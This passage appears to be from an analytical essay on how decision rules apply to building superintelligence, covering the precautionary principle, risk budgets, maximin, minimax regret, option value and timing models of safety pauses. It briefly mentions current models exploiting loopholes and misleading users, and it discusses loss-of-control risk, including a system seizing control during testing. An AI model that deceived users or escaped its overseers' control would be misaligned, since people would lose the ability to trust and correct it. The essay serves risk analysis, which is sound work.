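One proof applies to a rule based only on the chance of a catastrophe. Under this rule, people should prefer the option with the lower chance, and options with equal chances are equally good. Suppose two AI projects each carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Project A has a 9% chance that people lose control but live comfortably and a 1% chance of extinction. Project B has a 1% chance of the first outcome and a 9% chance of extinction. The projects are equally good under the rule, yet A is clearly better because extinction is less likely. Defenders can avoid this objection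 by dropping the part of the rule about equal chances, so the proof does little to weaken their position.

The other proof is harder to rebut because it targets a weaker rule. Under this rule, people should reject an option if it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe than the alternative, the catastrophes are equally bad, and neither chance is negligible. Peterson argues that this conflicts with the idea that a large enough benefit can sometimes make up for some extra risk. Suppose one project has a 1% risk and would cure cancer, while another has a 3% risk and would end ageing. If the extra two percentage points are enough to trigger the rule, it requires rejecting the second project whatever the benefits. Stewart shows that accepting the riskier option in even one such case contradicts the rule.

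Critics have answered Peterson in several ways:

- Thomas Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof assumes people can compare fatal outcomes with ordinary ones, when the principle is for cases where they can't.
- Daniel Steel says there is no non-arbitrary way to find the benefit that exactly offsets an added risk of catastrophe.
- David Resnik doubts that the formal rules are what supporters of precaution have in mind.

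Stewart's version answers most of the first two objections, because it doesn't require a complete ranking of outcomes or an exact offset. Resnik's objection still stands, because a government that treats precaution as a guide to making policy, rather than a formula for ranking options, doesn't contradict itself.

People who do want a formula can apply the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. Stewart discusses a rule for cases where the probability lies within a range. The rule first keeps every option that has the highest expected value at some probability in the range. From those, it picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

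In Bostrom's cautious case, people have 40 years left without superintelligence and 60 with it if they survive. If the risk of extinction is between 1% and 50%, building gives an expected 59 years at best and 30 at worst. Both options pass the first step, and not building wins the second because its 40 years exceed building's worst case of 30. If the range is 1% to 20%, building wins because it gives at least 48 expected years. The rule therefore favors not building only if the top of the range is above the break-even risk, which is 33% here.

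Paul Bartha and his coauthors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and considering benefits only afterwards. No benefit could then justify building superintelligence while it carried a higher risk of catastrophe than abstaining. This position is consistent, but it gives up the trade-off between benefits and risk that made Peterson's second idea attractive.

Buchak's alternative seems better than either. She would give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them, while still letting good outcomes count for something. In one of her examples, a person weights the best outcome by the square of its probability, so a 90% chance of success counts as 81%. For extinction from superintelligence, this weighting lowers the break-even risk from 1 − *N*/*S* to 1 − √(*N*/*S*), where *N* and *S* are again the value of the ordinary future and of success.

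| Case | Ordinary break-even risk | With Buchak's extra caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% | 83% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 25% |
| 60 years of life | 33% | 18% |

Buchak's method allows for caution, but within limits. She thinks people can reasonably differ in how cautious they are, but that policymakers who don't know the attitudes of those affected should lean strongly towards caution. Her method needs a probability of catastrophe, so it can't help anyone who thinks that probability is unknowable.

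### A hundred small steps

Companies will probably approach superintelligence through a series of models, each slightly better than the last, so a ban may involve more than one decision. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that this creates a problem of scope. She draws on Johanna Thoma's work on risks that build up over many choices.

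Suppose a government forbids anything with more than a 1% chance of causing extinction, and 100 new models each carry a 0.2% chance. A regulator who judged each model separately would approve all 100. But the chance that humanity survives all of them is 0.998<sup>100</sup>, or about 82%, so the series carries an 18% risk, and a regulator who judged it as a whole would stop it.

Vredenburgh says that the precautionary principle doesn't determine which regulator is right. She thinks precaution may even favor going ahead with a single model, since the added risk is tiny and the benefits are large. Watching for the point where the total risk becomes too high doesn't help either, because the limit is likely to be vague and one more model never seems to make the difference. She expects politicians to prioritize the short term, as they have with climate change.

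Some of the danger may not come from any single model. She compares it to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks gradually held less cash in reserve and the system looked healthy until it failed. Central banks now run stress tests on whole portfolios, and she would like similar tests of how well institutions could withstand AI failures.

The most practical reply is to set a budget for the total risk. A 1% budget spread evenly over 100 models allows each about 0.01%, a twentieth of the risk per model in the example. The budget has to cover all developers together, because if 20 companies each released five of the models, each company's risk would be just under 1% but the total risk would be 18%.

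A risk budget requires accurate estimates of very small risks, which nobody can make yet. A fixed line is cruder but easier. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, prohibits training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. The line is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit, but it prevents developers from crossing it through a series of small steps that each look harmless.

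Part of the trouble also comes from using a threshold at all. A 0.2% risk of extinction means 16 million expected deaths among people now alive. A regulator who weighed those deaths against each model's benefits would have rejected any model that only wrote better software, and would not have had to decide where the series began.

### The price of precaution

Precaution also takes money and time, and a large enough threat could justify spending all of both. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) says the "price of precaution" includes direct spending, any new risks that the precautions create, and delayed benefits. For ordinary dangers, officials eventually decide that they know enough. But if the harm is the end of humanity, one more year of research always seems worth it.

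Munthe compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practice religion because even a small chance of eternal reward or punishment outweighs anything they give up in this life. He asks why people who worry about existential risk don't also attend mass as a precaution. Olle Häggström has answered that the evidence for religious threats is much weaker. Munthe calls any cutoff based on the strength of evidence arbitrary, but Häggström's answer is fair for AI, because researchers can already observe models exploiting loopholes and misleading users.

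Neither better evidence nor Steel's requirement that precautions be efficient determines when to stop taking precautions. Steel's requirement favors precautions that achieve safety with less sacrifice, but it doesn't set how much sacrifice is justified. Putting a finite value on survival, as Jones does when he values a life at $10 million, would set a limit. But for anyone who counts 10<sup>23</sup> future lives at full value, that limit is so high that almost any sacrifice is again justified.

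One of the two limits on precaution that Munthe suggests is to look for an option that is "good enough" and treat any further precaution as much harder to justify. He thinks the standard for "good enough" should be absolute, since people who already lived 300 years would have little reason to risk anything to live 400, while people who lived only 30 might have good reason to risk a lot to live 50.

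By that test, how much caution is justified depends largely on how bad it is to live about 73 years. If ageing is an emergency, as Bostrom thinks, a long wait does serious harm. Someone who finds today's lives good, and expects narrow AI to improve them, can justify far more caution. Munthe admits that he has no settled account of what counts as good enough.

His other suggestion, a practical one that he finds slightly more promising, is to fix the end points in advance and accept that they are partly arbitrary. People are reluctant to start huge projects without a clear plan, and once they have started, they find reasons to carry on. Governments could ban superintelligence for 15 years, fund a defined program of safety research, and commit to making a new decision at the end. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted sets no date for such a decision, and the Statement on Superintelligence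 sets conditions but no deadline for judging whether they have been met.

A deadline can force a decision without making superintelligence safe to build. If experts still put the risk at 10% when the research ended, governments would have to choose between building at that risk and renewing the ban, and applying the precautionary principle would still lead to conflicting answers.

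## Maximin, minimax regret and other rules that need no probabilities

Some decision rules use only the possible outcomes and how good or bad each would be. People can apply them without knowing how likely a catastrophe is, so they appeal to those who distrust the published estimates. But for superintelligence, one rule leads to a permanent ban, another to building at once, and a third to waiting.

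### One decision under five rules

The following illustration measures outcomes in expected years of remaining life per living person. It uses Bostrom's round figures of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if superintelligence succeeds. Catastrophe means only extinction, and the example leaves out wealth, future generations and medical progress from other sources.

Suppose one of three things is true, and nobody can say which: superintelligence is safe now, it will be safe only after 20 more years of work, or it will never be safe and no test would reveal the danger.

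| | Safe now | Safe only after 20 years' work | Never safe, undetectably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Build after 20 years | 865 | 865 | 16 |
| Never build | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The middle row follows from the yearly death rate. If people have 40 years left on average, about 1 in 40 dies each year, and the share still alive after 20 years is e<sup>−20/40</sup>, or 61%. Including those who die during the wait, people live an average of 40 × (1 − 0.61), or about 16 years, before the launch. If the launch succeeds, the surviving 61% gain 1,400 years each, which adds 849 years per person alive today, for a total of 865. If it fails, the total is about 16 years.

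Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are 0 for building now, 16 for waiting and 40 for never building, so maximin favors never building. Maximax, the optimistic rule, compares the best outcomes instead. These are 1,400, 865 and 40, in the same order, so maximax favors building now.

Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice people could have made had they known the truth. For example, if superintelligence is safe now, waiting 20 years gives 865 years instead of 1,400, a regret of 535 years. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here means waiting.

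| Regret | Safe now | Safe only after 20 years' work | Never safe, undetectably | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0 | 865 | 40 | 865 |
| Build after 20 years | 535 | 0 | 24 | 535 |
| Never build | 1,360 | 825 | 0 | 1,360 |

Another approach is to treat the three possibilities as equally likely and average the results. Waiting again does best, with an average of 582 years, compared with 467 for building now and 40 for never building.

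The Hurwicz rule scores each option by giving its best outcome a weight *α* and its worst outcome the remaining weight, 1 − *α*. Building now is then worth 1,400*α* years and never building is worth 40, so the rule recommends building now once *α* passes 1/35, or about 3%. At that point the worst case has 34 times the weight of the best. Even someone who gives the worst case 30 times the weight of the best would therefore launch today, since building now would be worth 1,400/31, or about 45 years. Waiting never wins under this rule, because its value is always 61% of the value of building now plus 39% of the value of never building, which puts it between the two.

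Maximin favors never building only because the danger in the last column is undetectable. If 20 years of research would reveal the danger, people who had waited could decide not to build, and the 16 in the table would become 40. Waiting would then be at least as good as a permanent ban in every column and far better in two of them. A conditional prohibition with reliable tests would work this way.

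### Why not assume equal chances?

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it essentially arbitrary to assume that possibilities are equally likely when their probabilities are unknown, even though the assumption looks fair. People who have no reason to think one possibility more likely than another also have no reason to think them equally likely.

The answer also depends on how people divide up the possibilities. Suppose someone splits "safe now" into two cases, one in which AI is easy to align and another in which it never develops goals of its own. If all four possibilities are then equally likely, building now averages 700 years and waiting averages 653. The recommendation changes from waiting to building at once, even though the evidence is the same.

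The philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it. He thought they would use maximin. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions, and that people should instead maximize expected value as if they had an equal chance of being anyone.

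Harsanyi noted that his assumption could express the moral principle that everyone's interests deserve the same weight. That is a good reason to assign equal chances when the possibilities are people, but not when they are "safe now" and "never safe", because states of the world have no interests. Even Harsanyi's own use of the assumption is controversial, and Weithman argues in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* that a version of it is untenable.

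### Rawls's conditions for maximin

Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision. He called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and Sunstein quotes the three features that he thought made it reasonable:

1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. They care "very little, if anything" for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
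3. The other options have outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions in 2006. In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely each outcome is, B looks much better. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that people don't reorganize their lives around far-fetched disasters.

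Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops were good cases for maximin, and Jon Elster had argued similarly about nuclear power. Sunstein thinks the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason to doubt confident claims that a new technology meets the conditions for maximin. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about the standard environmental cases.

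Superintelligence comes fairly close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and he sees no basis for an answer. He also thinks that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare and that officials can usually give at least a range. But the published estimates for AI are so far apart that they hardly make a range.

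Extinction is an outcome people can hardly accept. But everyone now alive also dies under a ban, just later and one at a time. A terminally ill patient may find that guaranteed minimum as unacceptable as the risk of extinction.

The threat also seems realistic enough, given the researchers' warnings and the behavior of current models. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already requires a rough judgment of its probability. And if people screen the threats for realism, they should screen the benefits too. Someone who finds a 1,400-year life too speculative might replace it with 60 years, and then people would lose at most 20 years each under a permanent ban.

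### Do people care little for the gains?

If superintelligence could stop ageing, the choice of whether to build it falls far short of meeting this condition. Maximin guarantees the average person 40 more years, while success would bring 1,400. The people with the most to gain are guaranteed much less than the average. Someone with six months to live is guaranteed only those six months, and it is implausible that they would care little about living longer. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should, other things equal, want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

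Jones's model gives a way to measure how much people care about money in particular. With a risk aversion of 2, an American who consumes $40,000 a year already has six-sevenths of the satisfaction that unlimited wealth could bring. That person would be risking six units of satisfaction to gain one, and so comes close to meeting Rawls's condition.

By the same formula, someone who consumes $8,000 a year has only two units and could gain five, so their break-even risk from wealth alone would be 71% instead of 14%. The formula is crude for low incomes, since below about $5,700 a year it wrongly implies that life is worse than death. But it correctly shows that an extra dollar matters far more to the poor, and that a rich person's indifference to further gains is a bad guide to what everyone else wants.

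Supporters of a ban can reasonably answer that ordinary growth and aid from richer countries could raise an income of $8,000 without superintelligence, so the guaranteed minimum need not stay that low. This answer works for poverty but not for ageing, because redistribution can't give an 85-year-old another 40 years of life.

Perhaps people want a full natural life and don't much mind missing what would come after it. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* criticizes Rawls for similarly treating a person's plan of life as all or nothing, so that falling short is terrible and exceeding it is pointless, even though he elsewhere describes such a plan as a mosaic of many parts. Lifespan seems even less suited to an all-or-nothing view, given how much the elderly patients in the 1998 hospital study wanted to go on living.

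The case for maximin is strongest for healthy, well-off people who expect superintelligence to bring mainly wealth. Rawls's conditions for using the rule count against it for people who are dying or who expect superintelligence to stop ageing.

### Is maximin trivial, or too timid?

One objection to Rawls's conditions is that they make maximin trivial. If people can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a theory to know that. Sunstein agrees that the rule is easy to accept when following it requires giving up almost nothing, but says that real policy problems are rarely like that. He writes that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also lose "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Rawls's conditions do not support following maximin in these harder cases, where it requires giving up a lot.

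Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Suppose option A has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and welfare and a 0.0001% chance of a terrible outcome. Option B has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one only slightly better than A's worst. Maximin favors B, which seems crazy.

Sunstein rejects this objection because it relies on probabilities that people are assumed not to have. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, argued that everyone assigns probabilities in practice, since others could infer them from people's choices. Sunstein replies that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs never face real uncertainty.

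The reply is sound for pure Knightian uncertainty, but Sunstein concedes that the objection has force when people know a range for the probability. If everyone agreed that the chance of a terrible outcome was between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin would still require them to eliminate that risk.

That concession matters for superintelligence because, in the worked table, never building has the highest expected value only if the chance that superintelligence can never be made safe is above 97%. People who know almost nothing about the probabilities, but accept that this chance is below 90%, therefore know enough to prefer waiting to a permanent ban. They could reject this conclusion only by disputing the 1,400 years or by caring about something the table leaves out, such as future generations.

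### A rough test for when to use it

Sunstein suggests that people can do a crude cost-benefit analysis of maximin itself, without probabilities, by asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million a year at worst. Maximin favors banning it, but a ban would be foolish if a loss of $10 million is not very serious.

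The test requires people to say roughly how much better or worse each outcome is, not just to rank them. It counts against maximin in the worked table, where a ban protects people from losing 40 years each but gives up a possible 1,360. It favors maximin for the American in Jones's model, because a ban protects six units of satisfaction and gives up at most one.

Sunstein also worries that a society that spent heavily on every catastrophe with an unknown probability might have no money left for very bad hazards with a 90% chance of happening. Ageing is an extreme case, since it is close to certain.

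Even so, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he includes AI among his examples. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Excessive precaution is easy to accept for safety tests and licensing but much harder to accept for a permanent ban, given the gains he says people would lose.

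### When abstaining can also end in disaster

A war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone even if superintelligence is never built, so never building it does not guarantee the 40 years assumed in the worked table.

Suppose such a disaster would strike in ten years unless a superintelligence prevented it. People under a ban would live about 9 more years on average. Maximin would still favor the ban, because a failed launch would leave them with zero. If the disaster could strike tomorrow, the worst outcome of every option would be zero, so the options would tie under maximin. For people who care mainly about humanity's long future, the options would nearly tie even if the disaster were ten years away, because extinction in ten years is hardly better than extinction now.

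One solution is to ignore disasters that nobody can do anything about. Puppe and Schlag (2006) give this some formal support. They show that ignoring states whose payoffs are always lower than those in all other states is consistent with John Milnor's 1954 axioms for maximin. An asteroid that would kill everyone tomorrow whatever they did is such a state, but a war that superintelligence would have prevented is not, because building it would then have given people 1,400 years. The result therefore doesn't justify ignoring disasters that superintelligence might protect people from.

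Outcomes worse than extinction also have a large effect. Suppose a failed launch could leave people in lasting misery that they would count as −1,000 years. Maximin would still favor never building, and minimax regret would still favor waiting, but the Hurwicz rule would require a weight of 43% on the best case, instead of 3%, before it favored building.

But a ban might have an outcome worse than extinction, for instance if a government used weaker AI to make a tyranny permanent. If that were possible only under a ban or a delay, and the worst result of launching now were extinction, maximin would favor launching now. One such scenario can therefore reverse the recommendation, however unlikely it is. Gardiner's requirement that scenarios be realistic would exclude the most far-fetched ones, but people would then disagree about which scenarios were plausible, which is a disagreement about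 probability.

### Regret depends on the list of options

Minimax regret looks like the most sensible of these rules, because it gives weight to both lost lives and lost benefits. But adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule selects.

The worked table could also include a reckless launch, in which developers skip every safeguard and give the system unlimited power. Suppose this would bring 2,000 years if superintelligence is safe now, and misery worth −100 years otherwise. The largest regrets would then be 865 for building now, 965 for the reckless launch, 1,135 for waiting and 1,960 for never building. Minimax regret would switch from waiting to building now because the reckless launch raises the largest regret for waiting, even though the rule doesn't favor the reckless launch itself.

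Stewart describes the principle this violates, that an acceptable option should stay acceptable when other options are removed. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012) gives a similar example about a delivery, in which adding an option with twice the gains and losses of an existing one reverses the ranking of two others, even though the new option is not the best.

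*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that if an option is best in at least one state, someone can make that option win by adding a suitably designed alternative. Each option in the worked table is best in one column, so whoever writes the list of options could in principle get any of the three answers. The paper also shows that every rule based on regrets has this defect unless it amounts to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities, and people were trying to avoid relying on probabilities.

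Theorists can accept this by giving up a fixed ranking of options. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), for instance, instead describes what people would choose from each list of options. This approach is consistent, but it makes the choice of list very important in politics.

The result also depends on which options are included. Without the option to wait, the largest regret is 40 years for building and 1,360 for a ban, so the rule favors building. If success meant 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the regret from a ban would fall to 20 and the rule would favor the ban. With only these two options, and extinction counted as zero, minimax regret favors building whenever success is more than twice as good as the ordinary future. Assuming a 50% risk of extinction would give the same answer.

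The recommendation also varies with age, so applying the rule requires deciding whose life to put in the table, even though it requires no probability of catastrophe. The rule recommends building now for anyone with less than about 28 years left, and waiting for anyone with more. For someone with 5 years left, the largest regret is about 31 years for building now and 1,369 years for waiting, since they would probably die during the wait.

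### When people know a range

Most people who worry about superintelligence can say something about the risk, even if they can't give a single figure. When uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein recommends break-even analysis. For example, if a technology costs $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion, a ban would be a mistake wherever in that range the benefits fall.

Suppose the risk of extinction from building superintelligence is between 20% and 50%. The break-even risks calculated earlier then give these answers to the choice between building and never building:

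| What success would bring | Break-even risk | If the risk is between 20% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life, all years counting equally | 97% | Build |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | Depends on the risk |
| 60 years of life | 33% | Depends on the risk |
| Only wealth, with a risk aversion of 2 | At most 14% | Don't build |

A person with the 97% threshold should build even at the top of the range, and a person with the 14% threshold should refuse even at the bottom. They could agree that the risk was exactly 30% and still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how good success would be. That depends partly on medicine and partly on how much they value extra years and extra money.

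A wider range of possible risk settles the choice in fewer cases. If the risk could be anywhere from 0.01% to 95%, every threshold in the table except 97% falls inside that range.

The missing probability matters to people whose thresholds fall inside the range, and how they respond depends on why they are cautious. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. Some people are averse to ambiguity, so when they lack a precise probability they act as if the unfavorable probabilities in the range were correct. Others give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the odds.

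Suppose two people expect success to bring 60 years of life, but one is averse to ambiguity and the other to risk. If they know only that the risk is between 20% and 50%, both refuse to build. Suppose research then shows that it is exactly 25%. The ambiguity-averse person no longer has a reason to assume the worst and would build, because 25% is below their threshold of 33%. The risk-averse person, using Buchak's weighting from the previous section, has a threshold of 18% and would still refuse.

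## Whether waiting is worth its cost

People who expect research to narrow down the risk, as in the last example, have a reason to wait. But tens of millions of people die every year, so waiting is worthwhile only if researchers can make superintelligence safer, or find out how safe it is, fast enough.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while people learn more. Economists worked out the idea for decisions such as whether to build on a wilderness. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on, even if it turns out to have been worth more than the buildings. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development in such cases. Claude Henry reached a similar result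 the same year.

The OECD gives three conditions for this kind of option value: people are uncertain about the outcome, they can't reverse the decision, and they have an opportunity to learn more before making it. The outcome of launching a superintelligence is uncertain, and nobody could reverse an extinction. The argument for waiting therefore depends on whether people would learn anything while they waited.

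Waiting causes irreversible losses too. A delay leaves humanity free to launch superintelligence later, but people who die in the meantime can't benefit from it, and Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could become permanent.

Even a perfect safety test may not be worth a long wait. Suppose superintelligence has a 50% chance of being safe, and such a test will be ready in ten years. Bostrom's figures are 1,400 years of life if superintelligence succeeds and 40 without it. Launching now then gives people 700 expected years. Waiting, and launching only if the system passes, gives them about 570, because in his model roughly a fifth of them die before the test is ready. If success would bring only 60 years of life, waiting is best, giving about 48 expected years compared with 30 for launching now and 40 for never building superintelligence.

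The test is worth so little in the optimistic case because a warning only lets people keep the 40 years of life they would have had anyway. Research that made a dangerous system safe would be worth far more, since it would give them 1,400 years.

This reason for delay would disappear if nobody could learn anything or make the system safer. People would face the same gamble in 2050 as they do today, except that many of them would have died. The choice would be between building now and never building. Permanent uncertainty about superintelligence could therefore support a permanent ban or no ban, but not a pause. The lack of a safety proof doesn't by itself make the uncertainty permanent, because researchers could still gather evidence about a particular design.

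### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom's simplest timing model assumes that safety research lowers the risk by a constant percentage each year. The launch date that gives people now alive the most expected years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

The symbols are:

- *t*\*: the best number of years to wait
- *p*₀: the probability of extinction if somebody launches today
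- *r*: the rate at which that probability falls. If it falls by a share *g* each year, *r* is −ln(1 − *g*), so a 10% yearly fall makes *r* about 0.105
- *m*₀ and *m*₁: the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, again 2.5% and about 0.07%
- ln: the natural logarithm

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

The formula comes from comparing the benefit of a little more waiting with its cost. If the current risk is *p*, another year of safety research lowers it by about *r* × *p*. In the same year a share *m*₀ of people die, and a launch would have saved them with probability 1 − *p*. People should stop waiting when the two are about equal. (The small term *m*₁ enters because a year spent waiting is also a year of life.)

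If the risk falls by 10% a year, they become equal when it reaches 18.6%. A starting risk of 20% is only slightly above that, which is why the wait mentioned earlier is 8 months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 9 years. The table applies the formula to other rates.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
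| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 5% | 32% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait makes sense only if safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting gains too little, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

The ability to wait greatly reduces the risk that people should accept. In the choice between building now and never building, Bostrom's break-even risk was 97%. If people can wait and the risk falls by 10% a year, they should wait whenever it is above 19%, even though they would still prefer launching at a 90% risk to a permanent ban. Even if life after superintelligence were infinitely good, the threshold would rise only to 19.2%, because people who wait can still have that life later.

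The exact date matters much less in some cases than in others. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting 8 months adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If it starts at 50%, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910.

People who discount the future should wait longer. With Bostrom's discount rate of 3% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 2.6 years for a 20% starting risk, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 for a 50% one.

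Bostrom's annual death rate of 1 in 40 needs a bigger correction. It is too high for the coming years, because the world's population is fairly young and most deaths will come late. The rate in 2025 was about 1 in 130. Using that rate in the formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6% and lengthens the wait to 11 years when the risk starts at 20%. The true wait is slightly shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But Bostrom's own goal of maximizing expected life still implies a wait of roughly ten years, which is much longer than 8 months.

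### When only extinction counts

Bostrom cites a simpler model that Damon Binder published in 2021. It counts only humanity's survival, not individual deaths, so the only drawback of waiting is the background risk of extinction.

Let *b* be that background risk per year. Another year of waiting adds a risk of about *b* × (1 − *p*) and removes *r* × *p*. People should launch when these are equal, which happens at

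*p* = *b* / (*b* + *r*)

If *b* is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, they should launch when that risk reaches 0.94%. From a starting risk of 20%, that takes about 29 years, compared with 8 months in Bostrom's model.

The two models use almost the same equation. If Bostrom's *m*₁ were zero, his threshold would be *m*₀ / (*m*₀ + *r*), which is Binder's threshold with the death rate in place of the background risk. A death rate of 2.5% is 25 times a background risk of 0.1%, so the loss from a year of waiting is 25 times as large. Choosing between the models is therefore mostly choosing between the person-affecting and impersonal views.

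Both kinds of loss are large. Waiting 29 years instead of 8 months raises humanity's chance of survival from 81% to 96%. But at the death rate Bostrom uses, about half of the people now alive would die before the wait ended, and the life expectancy of everyone now alive would fall from about 1,120 years to 690.

The result also depends on the background risk, *b*, which nobody knows well. If *b* were 1%, the wait would be about 8 years. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nuclear war has a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe. If that were the only background danger, the wait would be over 70 years. But the paper also argues that new technologies such as synthetic biology are a much greater danger, and that countering them is the strongest reason to want superintelligence sooner.

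### Does the risk keep falling?

Both models assume that the risk falls toward zero at a constant percentage rate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. The 10% a year in the examples is illustrative.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives reasons for progress to slow down or speed up. Researchers may solve the easy problems first and then get stuck, but more people may also join the field, and their work may become more relevant as the design of the first superintelligence becomes clearer. Its guess is that the risk was about 50% in 2022 and would fall by one percentage point a year, to almost zero after 50 years.

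If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls steadily by one percentage point a year, the best time to launch depends on which losses count. In Bostrom's model, people should launch immediately, because the deaths during each year of waiting outweigh one point of added safety. If only extinction counts and the background risk is 0.1% a year, they should wait the full 50 years.

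Some of the danger might also be impossible to remove. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, but research can remove only 30 percentage points of it, and those shrink by 10% a year. By Bostrom's method, people should then wait 6.7 years instead of 9.4 and launch at a 35% risk instead of 19%. They accept a higher risk because further waiting would reduce it less. Someone who finds that unacceptable probably gives weight to humanity's survival as well as their own.

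The risk could rise during a delay. If companies kept improving chips and algorithms during a ban, the first system they built afterwards might be more capable, and so more dangerous, than one built today. Waiting would then help only if safety research outpaced that progress.

### Early pauses and late ones

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. In his multiphase model, research makes moderate progress before AGI. Afterwards, there are four stages:

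1. a few weeks or months of very rapid progress
2. about a year of fast progress, with help from advanced AI
3. several years at roughly the earlier pace
4. very slow progress from then on

For a wide range of initial risk levels, the best pause begins when AGI is ready and lasts from a few months to a few years. People should often reach that point sooner, so that the months when safety work is most productive start earlier. Bostrom summarizes this reasoning as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

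The pause is short because, by the earlier formula, the same percentage cut in risk removes fewer percentage points as the risk falls. Research then has to cut the remaining risk by a larger percentage each year to justify the deaths that occur during another year of waiting.

| Current risk | Yearly fall needed to justify waiting, at Bostrom's death rate | At the actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
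| 20% | 9% | 3% |
| 10% | 20% | 6% |
| 5% | 37% | 12% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% |

At the actual death rate, even moderate progress on safety justifies waiting until the risk is fairly low. With this correction, the case for a late pause still holds, but the case for a brief one is weaker.

Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about when to pause. He models an AI lab during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates top experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this period would last 18 months. In the group's example, the chance of losing control during that period is 75% if nobody slows down. From the group's figures, Gan infers that a month of safety research at the usual level would remove about 8% of all later danger.

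In his model, some of the danger comes from training stronger systems and some from keeping existing ones running. A pause stops only the training. The value of pausing for another month is roughly

*m* × *A* − *w*

where *m* is the share of later danger that a month of research removes, *A* is the total danger still ahead, and *w* is the monthly danger from the system the lab already has. At the start, almost all the danger lies ahead and the current system is fairly harmless, so a month is very valuable. After about 16 of the 18 months, *w* exceeds *m* × *A*, and a pause with ordinary safety research makes things worse. A pause that teaches nothing has no benefit to set against the extra exposure.

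A year-long pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. Starting the pause later is clearly better only if both stronger systems make research more productive and early lessons become outdated. If research becomes three times as productive and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is just after the ninth month, but waiting until then lowers the final risk only from 30% to 27%.

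Bostrom and Gan disagree mainly about whether a powerful system is dangerous before its launch. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a lab can safely study a finished AGI for years. Gan assumes the danger starts earlier, which seems more realistic because a system capable of taking control might do so while researchers are testing it. Reaching AGI quickly to study it is therefore good advice only if the lab can contain it.

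Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on the danger and a delay of at most one year. In his scenario, the danger from the final system would be about 57 times the limit without safety research. Reducing it to the limit would take at least 17 months, even if the lab devoted all its computing power to safety. The regulator has 30 months, but the lab also needs computing power for development.

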